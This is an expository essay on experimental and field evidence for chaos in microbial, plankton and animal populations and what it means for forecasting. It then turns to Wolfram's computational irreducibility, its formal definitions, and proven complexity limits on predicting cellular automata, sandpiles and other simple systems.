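Becks, Hilker and colleagues (2005), in *Experimental demonstration of chaos in a microbial food web*, produced steady, cyclic and irregular population dynamics by changing only the rate at which fresh medium flowed into the vessel. They grew two species of bacteria and a single-celled predator that eats both in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant inflow of fresh medium and an equal outflow. The predator preferred the bacterium that would otherwise have driven out the other. When the inflow replaced 90% of the vessel's volume per day, one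 bacterium died out and the other two species settled at steady numbers. At 75% all three species settled at steady numbers, and at 45% they went through regular cycles. At 50% the numbers fluctuated irregularly in every run, and no two of the four main runs looked alike, although all the vessels had started with the same mixture. In a further run, the researchers raised the rate from 50% to 75% after 30 days, and the fluctuations died away in about five days.

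Becks and colleagues found positive Lyapunov exponents only at the 50% dilution rate. They used the direct method, which has a 66% false-positive rate, on at most 55 days of daily samples. That would be weak evidence on its own, but it is strengthened by the results from the other vessels, where the same method and equipment gave negative exponents for steady populations and exponents near zero for cycling ones.

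The longest of these experiments began in March 1989, with 90 litres of Baltic Sea water over 10 centimetres of sediment in a plastic cylinder kept at constant temperature, light and aeration. Twice a week, someone counted ten groups of organisms, from bacteria and algae to small crustaceans. In *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008) analysed 2,319 days of these counts, 690 for each group. The populations varied over several orders of magnitude and never settled.

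Benincà and colleagues applied all the tests. They trained a neural network to predict each group from its own numbers and those of its predators and its food, which for algae means nutrients. Predicting a few days ahead, the network explained 70 to 90% of the variation for most groups. At 15 to 30 days it explained much less, but still did better than the best linear model. The direct method, with six lagged values, gave nearly the same exponent for all nine series they could apply it to, averaging 0.057 per day. The Jacobian method gave 0.04 per day for the whole food web, with a lower confidence bound of 0.03, so noise is unlikely to explain the result. However, the experiment used only one tank, and nobody has shown that a second would behave the same way.

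The authors compare their horizon of 15 to 30 days with that of a weather forecast, but the causes differ. At 0.057 per day, an error grows only two- to sixfold in that time. The population forecasts fail so soon because they start with large errors, so the limit is a practical one. By the single-rate formula, counts ten times more accurate would extend the horizon by about 40 days, provided that chance births and deaths did not introduce new errors.

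*Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems* reports chaos-like swings even in cultures of a single microbe species under constant conditions, and notes that most experimental records are too short to reveal them.

### Chaos in the wild

On a rocky shore in a New Zealand marine reserve, barnacles settle on bare rock, algae crust over the barnacles, and mussels overgrow both. The mussels eventually break off, leaving bare rock again. The marine biologist Bill Ballantine recorded this every month for more than 20 years. Benincà, Ballantine and two co-authors analysed the record in *Species fluctuations sustained by a cyclic succession at the edge of chaos* (2015). The cycle was irregular but took about two years. The overall Lyapunov exponent was indistinguishable from zero, while the short-term exponents alternated between negative and positive during the cycle.

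A press release, *Ecosystems not searching for balance* (2015), called this the first field evidence for chaos in a community of many species. An exponent of zero is on the border of chaos, so "edge of chaos", the phrase in the paper's title, is a better description. Small errors grow in some phases of the cycle and shrink in others. A forecaster can be confident about the order in which the species will replace one another, but not about when.

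To estimate how common chaos is beyond a single shore, Rogers, Johnson and Munch surveyed 172 records from a global database of 4,471, keeping only those with at least 30 observations and good data. The records covered 138 kinds of organism at 57 places. The Jacobian method classified 58 records (34%) as chaotic, and the other two reliable methods gave 41% and 51%. A 2007 survey had found chaos in 1 of 634 records.

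Most of the difference comes from the number of lagged values. The earlier surveys mostly fitted models in which the next count depends only on the last one, with the effect of every other species treated as noise. When Rogers and her colleagues restricted their own method to a single lag, the share of chaotic records fell from 34% to 9.9%. With the standard equations of the earlier surveys, it fell to 6% or less. Aaron King, an ecologist who commented on the work for Quanta Magazine (2022), thought the team had looked for chaos in a more sensible way. *Chaos in ecology is more common than you think*, a post about the survey, makes the same point about May's logistic map, which was important for the theory of chaos but describes real populations poorly.

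The length of the record also affects whether chaos is detected. Of the 57 records with at least 70 observations, 58% were chaotic. When the researchers cut all the chaotic records down to their last 30 observations, 42% no longer counted as chaotic.

So does the kind of organism:

| Group | Records | Share classed as chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| Plant plankton | 21 | 81% |
| Animal plankton | 13 | 77% |
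| Insects | 21 | 43% |
| Bony fishes | 17 | 29% |
| Birds | 62 | 18% |
| Mammals | 38 | 16% |

Chaos was detected less often in species with long generations. The difference may be real, since long-lived animals interact more weakly with their surroundings from month to month. It may also be an effect of the data, because 30 yearly counts cover far fewer generations of a mammal than of an insect.

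The estimate that a third of the records are chaotic depends on which records are counted and how. Plankton supplied 27 of the 58 chaotic records, and 33 of the 34 plankton records came from a single place. Without plankton, the share is 22%. If each place counts once, 12 of the 57 places were chaotic, or 21%. The true share could also be higher than a third, because the Jacobian method misses 29% of chaotic records and wrongly flags only 4% of the others. If p is the true share, the method should classify 0.71p + 0.04(1 − p) of the records as chaotic, and setting this equal to the observed 0.34 gives p = 45%. This correction assumes that the error rates from the simulations hold for real populations. All these estimates are far above 1 in 634.

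### Could it still be noise?

The records classified as chaotic were, if anything, slightly more predictable than the rest. They should have been less predictable if the method were mistaking noise for chaos. The method classified 58 of the 172 records as chaotic, whereas a false-positive rate of 4% would have produced only about 7 if none were. Long-term trends can also imitate chaos, but they affected only six records, and reclassifying those six as non-chaotic lowers the chaotic share to 30%.

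Most of the plankton records came from the open sea, where currents carry patches of plankton past the sampling point, so the counts might have changed because the water moved. Rogers and her colleagues repeated the analysis on 34 records of animal plankton from three lakes and found chaos in 47% of them.

A harder objection is that these records are too short to establish chaos in the strict sense, which concerns the long-run average. *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos*, a recent laboratory study, states that estimating the exponent precisely requires at least 10,000 observations. The longest record in the main survey had 197. Fewer observations can be enough to get the sign right, and the laboratory study, whose populations were still changing over the observation period, relied only on the sign. Its tests also classified a purely random model as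 chaotic significantly less often than the real organisms. For a field record, a positive exponent means that small errors grew during the years of observation. That is enough for forecasting the next few years, but it doesn't prove that the population is permanently chaotic.

A positive Lyapunov exponent does not show where a population's irregularity comes from. It could come from the weather, which is chaotic and affects nearly every population. The plankton tank experiment ruled this out by keeping conditions constant, which is not possible at sea. Recent modelling suggests that the effects of weather may be hard to separate from chaos generated within the community. *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings* describes a simulated community that becomes chaotic when its temperature follows the seasons or varies at random. For the random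 case, the researchers had to replace the usual indicators with a measure that can detect chaos in the presence of noise. In *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024) model a community without weather and find that chaos is the normal result when species interact strongly and immigration keeps any of them from dying out.

The laboratory evidence for chaos has held up better than any single field case. A recent review, *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series*, still uses the beetles and the Baltic plankton as its examples of chaotic or strongly nonlinear populations.

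### What a manager can forecast

Suppose a manager's counts are accurate to 10% and a forecast is useful until it is wrong by 50%. The error may then grow fivefold, and the horizon is ln 5 / λ. For the laboratory populations this gives:

| Population | Exponent | Error doubles in | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbial food webs | 0.08–0.20 per day | 3–9 days | 8–20 days |
| Baltic plankton | 0.04–0.057 per day | 12–17 days | 28–40 days |
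| Flour beetles at c = 0.35 | 0.096 per two weeks | 14 weeks | 34 weeks |

These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that nothing new disturbs the population after the count. In practice, the plankton forecasts lost most of their skill after 15 to 30 days. Still, someone protecting a grain store from beetles like these could plan a few months ahead from one good count. New counts would extend the forecast, because the error in a new count is smaller than the error that has grown since the last one.

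No one has measured a prediction horizon of this kind for fish, and the two obvious ways of estimating one give very different results. Benincà and colleagues suggest that many food webs may become unpredictable after 5 to 15 generations, as the plankton in their experiment did. For a fish that first breeds at three years old, that would be 15 to 45 years. But Rogers and her colleagues found that, among chaotic populations, the Lyapunov exponent falls only slowly with body mass, roughly as mass to the power −0.15. A one-kilogram fish weighs about 30 million times as much as one of the small crustaceans in the Baltic tank, so its errors should grow about 13 times more slowly. Lengthening the plankton's horizon by that factor gives 7 to 13 months. The second estimate uses data from many species and is probably closer, but it still requires a large extrapolation from plankton to fish.

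A fishery manager who sets annual catch limits may therefore be working close to the prediction horizon, at least for the minority of fish stocks that are chaotic. Rogers told SciTechDaily that managers who ignore chaos risk missing short-term forecasts that methods suited to chaotic systems could provide, and trusting long-term predictions too much. The survey supports her first point, since its chaotic records were slightly more predictable one step ahead than the others. On long-term prediction, Ye, Deyle and Sugihara (2015) accept in *Predicting the Future in a Nonlinear World* that predicting the exact state of an ecosystem decades ahead may be impossible.

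The usual long-term target, a steady stock that yields the same catch every year, makes little sense for a population whose size never settles. A manager can instead aim to keep the stock within a range. Coarser features may still be predictable over the long term. In the model of Mallmin and colleagues, each species switches between rarity and abundance almost at random, but the proportion of rare to abundant species stays the same.

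Harvesting also changes the system the manager is trying to predict. In the beetle cultures, removing adults and changing the survival of pupae made a steady population fluctuate. In the chemostat, a faster flow steadied a fluctuating community within about five days. A forecast based on years of light fishing may therefore fail under heavy fishing, even well inside its horizon.

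## Computational irreducibility: Wolfram's claim and its formal definitions

A more accurate count of the organisms extends the forecast for a beetle culture or a plankton tank, but better measurement can't help predict the centre column of rule 30, because its starting state is already known exactly. Predicting that column would require a way to find its value at row one billion, for example, without computing the rows in between. Wolfram argued that no such shortcut exists for most systems with complicated behaviour.

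### The claim and its parts

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), Wolfram treated physical processes as computations. According to Zwirn and Delahaye, he conjectured that in most cases, someone who can simulate a system step by step cannot find a later state without tracing each step. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself" (quoted in Tabatabaei Ghomi, *Setting the Demons Loose*, 2022).

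That sentence defines irreducibility but does not show that any system has it. Wolfram conjectured that irreducible systems are common, both among simple programs and in nature. He based this on his principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are computations of equal sophistication. In particular, they should be universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation given a suitable initial condition. A forecaster's computer is at best universal too, so it should have no general advantage over the system it is used to predict.

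A universal system need not be computationally irreducible. Suppose a machine carries out the steps of a universal computer but idles for one tick before the first step, two before the second, and so on. It is still universal, but its first million ticks contain only about 1,400 computing steps, and a simulation could skip the rest. Wolfram accepts that proving a system universal does not show how long it takes to compute a particular result.

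The evidence for Wolfram's principle is mostly experimental. He ran all 256 elementary rules and many other simple programs, and for some of them nobody has found a shortcut. One of the 256, rule 110, has turned out to be universal. In 2007 he offered a prize for settling whether a certain very small Turing machine is universal. (A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape.) Someone proved within months that it is, and Wolfram counts this as strong evidence for his principle. The proof supports the view that universality is common among simple systems, but it is weaker support for irreducibility because of the gap between the two.

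### The shortcut for rule 90

Under rule 90, a cell turns black if its left and right neighbours differ. In other words, its next value is the sum of the two neighbours modulo 2. Pascal's triangle grows in the same way, each number being the sum of the two above it. So from a single black cell, row n (counting the start as row 0) contains the binomial coefficients C(n, 0), C(n, 1), …, C(n, n) modulo 2, with a white cell between each pair. For row 5 the coefficients are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1, which gives

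```
1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1
```

A theorem by the French mathematician Édouard Lucas makes it unnecessary to calculate the coefficients. C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 above it in the binary form of n. Take row 1,000 and the cells for k = 40 and k = 41, which are 80 and 82 places from the left end:

```
1000  =  1111101000
  40  =  0000101000   every 1 has a 1 above it: black
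  41  =  0000101001   the last 1 does not: white
```

Ten binary digits are enough to determine the colour of a cell that a simulation would reach after 1,000 rows. The shortcut also works for any other starting row, because the pattern grown from several black cells is the sum, modulo 2, of the patterns grown from each cell alone.

Rule 90 also looks random when it starts from a random state. Tabatabaei Ghomi, describing Wolfram's classes of behaviour, even uses it as the example of the random-looking class, for which Wolfram says there is no alternative to simulation. A random appearance is therefore poor evidence of irreducibility.

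### Why the method fails for rule 30

Rule 30 multiplies two of its cells as well as adding, so the patterns from separate black cells no longer simply add up. There are formulas of the same kind near the edge of its pattern, though. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, works them out for the diagonals parallel to the right edge. On the eighth diagonal, the cell in row n is black when

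C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16)

is odd. Lucas's theorem gives the answer for row one billion as easily as for row ten.

The centre column, however, crosses a new diagonal in every row, so it has crossed a billion of them by row one billion. Nersissian proved that the diagonals' periods grow without limit. The 54th takes 4,194,304 rows to repeat, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. A diagonal's formula is quick to use once found, but there is no known limit on the work of finding one for a deep diagonal.

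Rule 30 also produces a far wider variety of functions than rule 90. If a few starting cells hold letters that stand for unknown colours, each later cell is a function of those letters. With five letters, rule 90 can produce at most 64 functions, because every cell is a sum of some of the letters, possibly plus 1. Castronuovo, Dennunzio and Margara (2026), in *Computing Functions Through the Orbits of Dynamical Systems*, checked by computer that rule 30 produces all 4,294,967,296 possible functions of five letters from a single start. They conjecture that the same holds for any number of letters. This property is different from universality and sets no minimum on computing time, but it rules out any shortcut that depends, as rule 90's does, on the cells being simple sums.

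### The three prize questions in 2026

Wolfram's prizes of 2019 ask three questions about the centre column:

1. Does it always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take an effort that grows at least in proportion to n?

In October 2026, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler still listed all three as open.

Mathematicians have made the most progress on the first question, because rule 30's columns can be computed from right to left. A cell's next value is its left neighbour plus (itself OR its right neighbour), modulo 2, so two adjacent columns determine every column to their left. Erica Jen used this in 1986 to prove that no two columns can both become periodic. If they did, everything to their left would be periodic too, which is impossible for a pattern that grows from a finite start.

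*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) proves that, from a finite start, no column can settle on one colour forever. If a column stays black, the sideways rule makes the column to its left stay white. A column can stay white forever only if there are infinitely many black cells to its left, which a finite start cannot produce. Jen's earlier results had already excluded a column that stays black. Rule 90 has no such restriction, since starting with one black cell on each side of a white cell keeps the middle column white forever. The next case for rule 30, a column that repeats every two steps, is still open.

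On the second question, averages over all starting rows are easy to calculate. Flipping the cell n places left of centre in the starting row always flips the centre cell in row n, so exactly half of all starting rows make that cell black. But the prize concerns one particular starting row, and the average doesn't determine what happens there. The experimental evidence is good. Wolfram found that every possible block of up to 22 cells turns up within the first 59 million rows.

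The third question is the closest to irreducibility, but its condition is weaker than the 2002 definition. Direct simulation takes about n² cell updates, and the question is only whether the effort must grow as fast as n. Wolfram calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary and does not doubt that regularities in the pattern could bring the effort below n². On an ordinary computer, storing the outcomes of small blocks of cells in a table already reduces the work by a factor that grows slowly with n. An irreducible system must therefore allow no *substantial* saving, and a definition has to specify how much is substantial.

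Even the weaker condition may be very hard to prove. Wolfram notes that almost all the explicit lower bounds mathematicians have found for particular computations amount to the time needed to read the input. For row one billion, the input is a number with only 30 binary digits, and nobody has proved that finding the cell takes close to a billion steps.

### Why complexity, depth and speed do not define it

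Zwirn and Delahaye set out to define Wolfram's idea formally. The obvious definition, that a program can reach state n only by going through the n − 1 earlier states, is too strict. A program could run rule 30 with black and white swapped and swap them back at the end. It would save no work, even though it would never produce the actual earlier rows.

They considered defining irreducible automata as those whose rows grow in algorithmic complexity as the row number n grows. The algorithmic complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This definition doesn't separate irreducible automata from easily predicted ones. An automaton that adds a black cell at each end of a black bar is easy to predict, but the bar's length depends on n, so a program that prints row n must contain n, and the row's complexity grows as n's does. The complexity of Rule 30's rows grows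 no faster, since a short program can print row n by storing the rule and n.

Charles Bennett's logical depth is the time a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest description. Depth describes one row at a time, and the shortest description may be a different program for each row, whereas irreducibility requires that no single program gives every row quickly. This difference remains even when a row's depth is about n² steps, which would seem to reflect all the work of the simulation. Depth also fails for yes-or-no questions. The answer to whether the billionth cell in the centre column is black is one binary digit, and the program "print 1" or "print 0" produces it at once, though finding out which to use may take a billion steps.

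Zwirn and Delahaye next considered defining a system as irreducible if no program that works for every n is faster than the simulation. They thought this condition was necessary but not sufficient, because a program might take as long as the simulation without following the same steps. For example, in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute a distant digit of π without computing the earlier ones, but according to Wolfram, the effort to compute the nth digit this way is still at least proportional to n. A definition based on speed would be enough for forecasting, but Zwirn and Delahaye wanted to capture the stronger intuition that there is no way to reach the result without following the system's own steps.

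### The simulation and its approximations

Their definition starts from an enumerating machine, a program that writes out every state in order up to state n. A program counts as an approximation of an enumerating machine if it writes intermediate results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order, and a single helper program can quickly turn each rᵢ into state i. For example, a program that runs rule 30 with the colours swapped is an approximation, because a helper program can swap them back.

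The hard part of the definition is setting how fast the helper must be. If the fastest program takes time T(n) to reach state n, its average time per state is T(n)/n. The original definition required the helper's time to be negligible compared with this average. After the mathematician Serge Grigorieff found a counterexample, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) revised the definition to allow the helper a time of the same order as T(n)/n. With less time than that, Zwirn explains, an irreducible elementary automaton could have no helper. Simulating the automaton takes about n² steps, or n per row, and writing down a row of 2n + 1 cells already takes on the order of n steps.

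In the revised version, a function is strongly irreducible if every program that computes it works through such an approximation for every n, and irreducible if every such program does so for infinitely many n. The weaker definition includes a sequence that alternates between the values of a hard function and the number 1, even though half its entries are trivial to compute.

The main theorem states that no program can compute a strongly irreducible function faster than the best enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. The proof has three steps:

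1. Take any program M that computes the function. By definition, it works through an approximation.
2. Run the helper on each intermediate result and write down the true state. This turns M into an enumerating machine. The helper's n runs take at most about n × T(n)/n = T(n) steps in total, so the new machine is slower than M by at most a constant factor.
3. The new machine cannot be faster than the best enumerating machine, so M cannot be substantially faster either.

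The theorem confirms that the condition on the path implies the condition on speed, but it does not show that any system is irreducible. Showing that would require a proof that every possible program for the system effectively simulates it.

### No proven example

Zwirn and Delahaye listed some candidates for irreducibility, and known algorithms rule out several of them. One was 2ⁿ written in decimal, but repeated squaring reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in 14 multiplications instead of 999. A program that lists every power up to 2ⁿ must write about 0.15n² digits, whereas squaring with fast multiplication takes time that grows only slightly faster than n. By the theorem, 2ⁿ is not irreducible. The factorial n! is ruled out for a similar reason, and so is the nth prime, because mathematicians can count primes without listing them.

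Rules 30 and 110 were also on the list, and nobody has ruled them out. Zwirn later added a function based on Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. If the possible starting patterns are numbered, f(n) is how many of the first n still have live cells after n steps. Testing each pattern seems to be the only way to find f(n), but Zwirn had no proof of this.

In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) wrote that the irreducibility of rule 110 and of Langton's ant had still not been demonstrated. The ant walks on a grid, turning right on black squares and left on white ones, and changes the colour of each square it leaves. On a blank grid it wanders with no visible pattern for about 10,000 steps, then repeats a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line. Despite the early disorder, there is therefore a shortcut from that start, because the ant's position after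 a billion steps can be calculated from the cycle.

### Additive costs and computational sourcehood

*A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (Jonathan Gorard, 2023) uses category theory, the mathematics of how operations combine, to compare the work needed for two successive computations with the work needed for the combined computation. If the combined computation always takes as much work as the two separate ones together, the process is irreducible. If it takes less, the process is reducible to that extent. For example, finding a cell of rule 90 in row 2n instead of row n means checking one more binary digit, so the work hardly increases, whereas for an irreducible process it would double. Unlike Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, this one makes irreducibility a matter of degree. But applying it requires knowing how much work the best possible programs need, and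 nobody knows this for rule 30.

The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller drop the requirement about time, because they are interested in whether a deterministic agent can be the source of its own actions. They propose a property called computational sourcehood. As Clech (2026) summarises it in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, a process has this property if anyone who reproduces its behaviour must represent the relevant process itself, with its structure preserved. A very fast computer could therefore predict a person's choice early by running a copy of the person, and the person would still have sourcehood. Krumm and Müller tried to define the property formally in terms of which Turing machines can simulate which others, but they found obstacles and no complete definition. Their idea resembles Zwirn and Delahaye's condition on the path, but that condition is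 relevant to forecasting because it limits how quickly an outcome can be predicted, and sourcehood sets no such limit.

### Objections to the definition and the principle

One objection to the definition is that irreducibility may depend on how someone describes a system. Reisinger and colleagues, whose work Zwirn discusses, took a game with reducible rules and built an equivalent version that appeared irreducible. Zwirn's definition partly answers this objection, because he proved that if a quick program can convert each of two functions into the other, either both are irreducible or neither is. A change of description can therefore make a shortcut harder to notice, but it cannot remove it unless the conversion takes a lot of computation.

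One objection to Wolfram's principle, which is a conjecture, is that it is too vague to test. Tabatabaei Ghomi states it as the claim that every process is universal unless it settles into a constant or oscillating pattern. That version is false, because rule 90 does neither and is not universal, since it can only add. Wolfram's own wording exempts processes that are "obviously simple", and he can count rule 90's nested pattern among them. But then a defender could exempt any system for which someone finds a shortcut, by saying that it was simple after all. The prizes are the best reply to this objection, because they commit Wolfram to definite predictions. His principle implies that rule 30 is universal, and he strongly suspects that it is irreducible, so a fast program for computing its centre column would count heavily against him.

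In his 2002 review of *A New Kind of Science*, Scott Aaronson answered some of the book's questions about computational complexity with standard methods. He also showed that Wolfram's proposal for a deterministic model underneath quantum mechanics cannot agree with both special relativity and the correlations that physicists measure between entangled particles. This is a serious problem for Wolfram's attempt to describe all of nature as a simple program, but it does not affect the definition of irreducibility or the question of whether rule 30 has a shortcut.

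### Does irreducible mean unpredictable?

Tabatabaei Ghomi accepts Wolfram's principle for the sake of argument and asks what it would imply for prediction. If irreducibility means that a system is universal, no single algorithm can decide for every initial condition whether the system will halt. Different algorithms may still give the right answer for large classes of initial conditions, and scientists rarely need one method that covers every case.

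If irreducibility means what Zwirn and Delahaye say, it limits only how computing time grows as n increases. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with programs that count dividing bacteria. One adds the new bacteria one at a time, so its work doubles with each generation. Another does a fixed amount of work per generation, but that amount is large enough that the first program is faster until about the tenth generation. Because constant factors also matter in practice, a computer that simulated the weather a thousand times faster than real time could produce a forecast even if the weather were irreducible.

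Tabatabaei Ghomi mainly argues that prediction comes in degrees. Forecasters score themselves with measures such as the Brier score, which compares the probabilities they gave with what happened. In the form he uses, scores for a yes-or-no event run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Real forecasts are never perfect, and an irreducible system may still allow a fast approximate answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld, for instance, found simple large-scale descriptions of automata that seem irreducible in detail. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only when it must meet the highest standards of precision, cover unlimited time or work for every case. Wolfram had conceded something similar in 1984, when he wrote that one could bound the long-run entropy (a measure of disorder) of complicated automata but not compute it to arbitrary precision.

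This argument is compatible with the definition but limits what anyone can infer from it. It refutes the inference from "irreducible" to "unpredictable", which some philosophers have used to explain why living things or minds seem to be more than their parts. But it does not show that a useful approximation always exists. Each cell in rule 30's centre column is either black or white, so no intermediate value can approximate it. A forecaster who gives even odds for every cell has a Brier score of 0.5, and nobody has found a way to do better at distant rows without running the automaton.

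## What has been proved about the cost of predicting simple systems

Nobody has proved that the centre column of rule 30 takes a long time to compute, but mathematicians have proved this of some other computations. The basic result, the time hierarchy theorem of the 1960s, is that a computer with somewhat more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye quote, "somewhat more" means a factor that grows faster than the logarithm of the input's length n. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n².

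The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program p, and the task is to run p on its own text for n² steps and then give the opposite of p's answer. Suppose a program q could always do this within n² steps. Given its own text, q would finish in time, and the correct answer would be the opposite of q's answer, so no such q exists. The logarithm accounts for the extra steps needed to run one program inside another.

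The theorem shows that hard problems exist, but not that forecasting a particular physical system is one of them. The proof uses a problem designed to contradict q, and the atmosphere was not designed that way. The theorem also allows large practical speedups. Zwirn and Delahaye quote a second theorem, which shows that a Turing machine can be redesigned to run almost any computation faster by any constant factor, for example by using new symbols that each encode many of the old ones.

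Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that a universal Turing machine cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about log² n. Such a machine runs every other program with little delay, so a much faster one would speed up all programs, including those that, by the theorem, cannot be sped up. Any universal system that simulates other computers efficiently therefore takes a lot of computation to predict from some initial conditions.

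### Rule 110 as an efficient computer

Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal, but his proof left open whether it is hard to predict. Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, explains why. Cook's proof used a chain of simulations, the first of which translated a Turing machine into a simpler system that stored the contents of the tape as a tally. This made the simulation exponentially slow, so the machine's hundredth step might correspond to something like row 2¹⁰⁰ of the automaton. A method that predicted row n in about log n steps would be no faster than running the machine itself, so Cook's proof did not rule out even this enormous shortcut.

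Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, found a faster route. They translated Turing machines efficiently into cyclic tag systems, which Cook had already shown how to run on rule 110. A cyclic tag system has a string of binary digits as its data and a fixed list of words as its program. At each step it deletes the first digit of the data. If that digit was 1, it adds the currently marked word to the end. It then marks the next word in the list, returning to the first after the last. With the words 001, 01 and 11 and the data 011, it runs like this:

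| Step | Marked word | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | 011 |
| 1 | 01 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 3 | 001 | 0111 |
| 4 | 01 | 111 |

In Neary's version of the proof, rule 110 simulates t steps of a given Turing machine in a number of steps that grows as t² log t. The starting row has the data in the middle, copies of the program filling the right side, and another repeated pattern filling the left.

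Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this rules out a shortcut for rule 110 like the one for rule 90, which needs only the binary digits of the row number and the cell's position. If a program could predict rule 110 that quickly from every starting row that has a short description, it could be used to find the result of 2ⁿ steps of any Turing machine in a time that grows only as a power of n. The theorem implies that some of those results take exponentially long, so no such program exists. This conclusion needs no unproved assumption, but it concerns starting rows that contain a suitable program surrounded by repeating patterns. Neary notes that an algorithm can always decide whether rule 110 will ever turn one given pattern into another on a blank background.

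### Would more processors help?

A computer with one processor needs about t² cell updates to run rule 110 for t rows. With a processor for every cell it needs only t rounds, because all the cells in a row can change at once. Some tasks speed up far more. A million processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NC is the class that a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of that length (*Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines both). A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be efficiently translated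 into it. As *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* points out, a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P, and P would equal NC.

Neary and Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. The problem is to decide, given a starting row, a position and a number t, whether the cell at that position is black after t steps. They showed that the general question of whether a given Turing machine accepts a given input within t steps can be translated into this one. Someone who could predict rule 110 quickly could therefore also answer the question about Turing machines quickly.

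So if P and NC are different, no parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can always predict t rows of rule 110 in time that grows as a power of log t. Smaller gains remain possible, such as √t rounds instead of t. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* sets a tighter limit for a simple model of a fluid, in which particles hop and collide on a grid. If another unproved assumption about parallel computing is true, predicting t steps of this model in parallel takes at least about √t rounds.

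The claim that P and NC differ is itself an unproved conjecture, and *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) describes it as a belief. Recent events are a reason not to treat such beliefs as theorems. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. He also reported their proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the still-open conjecture that P ≠ NP. His own confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation and rose to 96% after the proofs. None of this settles whether P equals NC.

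### Sandpiles and growing clusters

In the sandpile model, each cell of a grid holds grains of sand. On a square grid, a cell with four or more grains topples, sending one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. The prediction problem is to determine whether a given cell will ever topple. *The Computational Complexity of Sandpiles*, by Moore and Nilsson, resolves this problem for three dimensions, where a cell topples at six grains.

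A sandpile model in which cells topple at six grains can act as a logic circuit. A line of cells with five grains each acts as a wire, because each toppling sets off the next. If two wires meet at a cell with five grains, either signal topples it, which makes an OR gate. If the cell has only four grains, it topples only if both signals arrive, which makes an AND gate. Working out the output of a circuit of such gates is P-complete, so predicting the pile is too.

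In two dimensions this method fails because the wires, which are chains of toppling cells, have to cross. Gajardo and Goles proved that two such chains cannot cross on the ordinary square grid without interfering (Concha-Vega, Loubière and Perrot, 2026, *Non-Uniform and Weighted Crossing Gates in Two-Dimensional Sandpiles*). Crossings become possible if each cell also has diagonal neighbours and sends several grains to some of them. For the ordinary two-dimensional pile, nobody knows whether prediction is P-complete or in NC. In one dimension, Moore and Nilsson found an algorithm that predicts a row of n cells in about n log n steps, and a parallel one that takes about log³ n, both faster than simulating the pile.

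*Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* also lists diffusion-limited aggregation, a model of branching growth in which particles wander at random until they touch a cluster and stick. Because the process is random, the moves have to be part of the prediction problem's input, and the task is to find the cluster they produce. The proof uses moves chosen so that the growing cluster computes a circuit. It therefore shows that the cluster is hard to predict for some lists of moves, but doesn't establish how hard it is to predict for an ordinary random list.

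### Motion that no program can predict

All these problems have a time limit, so simulation eventually answers them. Without a time limit, simulation may never give an answer. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every Turing machine and input, whether the machine will ever halt. In 1990 Cristopher Moore proved that a single particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional force field can simulate any Turing machine. Everett (2026), in *Correspondences in Computational and Dynamical Complexity I*, credits Moore with the idea that basic questions about where such a system will go can be undecidable.

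Moore's encoding stores an entire tape of 0s and 1s in the position of one point. The symbols to the right of the machine's head are the binary digits of a number x, and the symbols to its left are those of a number y. When the head moves right, the first digit of x becomes the first digit of y. So x doubles and loses its whole-number part, while y halves and gains either 0 or one half. A few extra rules change the digits near the head. The machine halts when the point enters a certain region, so no program can decide for every starting point whether it will ever enter that region.

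In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and two colleagues used a map of this kind to construct a steady flow of a fluid without viscosity. The velocity at each place never changes, and a formula could give it for all time, but no program can decide in general whether a speck carried by the fluid will ever enter a given region. The speck repeatedly crosses a certain disc, and each return shifts its position on the disc as one step of the computation would. The fluid moves in a curved three-dimensional space whose geometry the mathematicians designed for the purpose.

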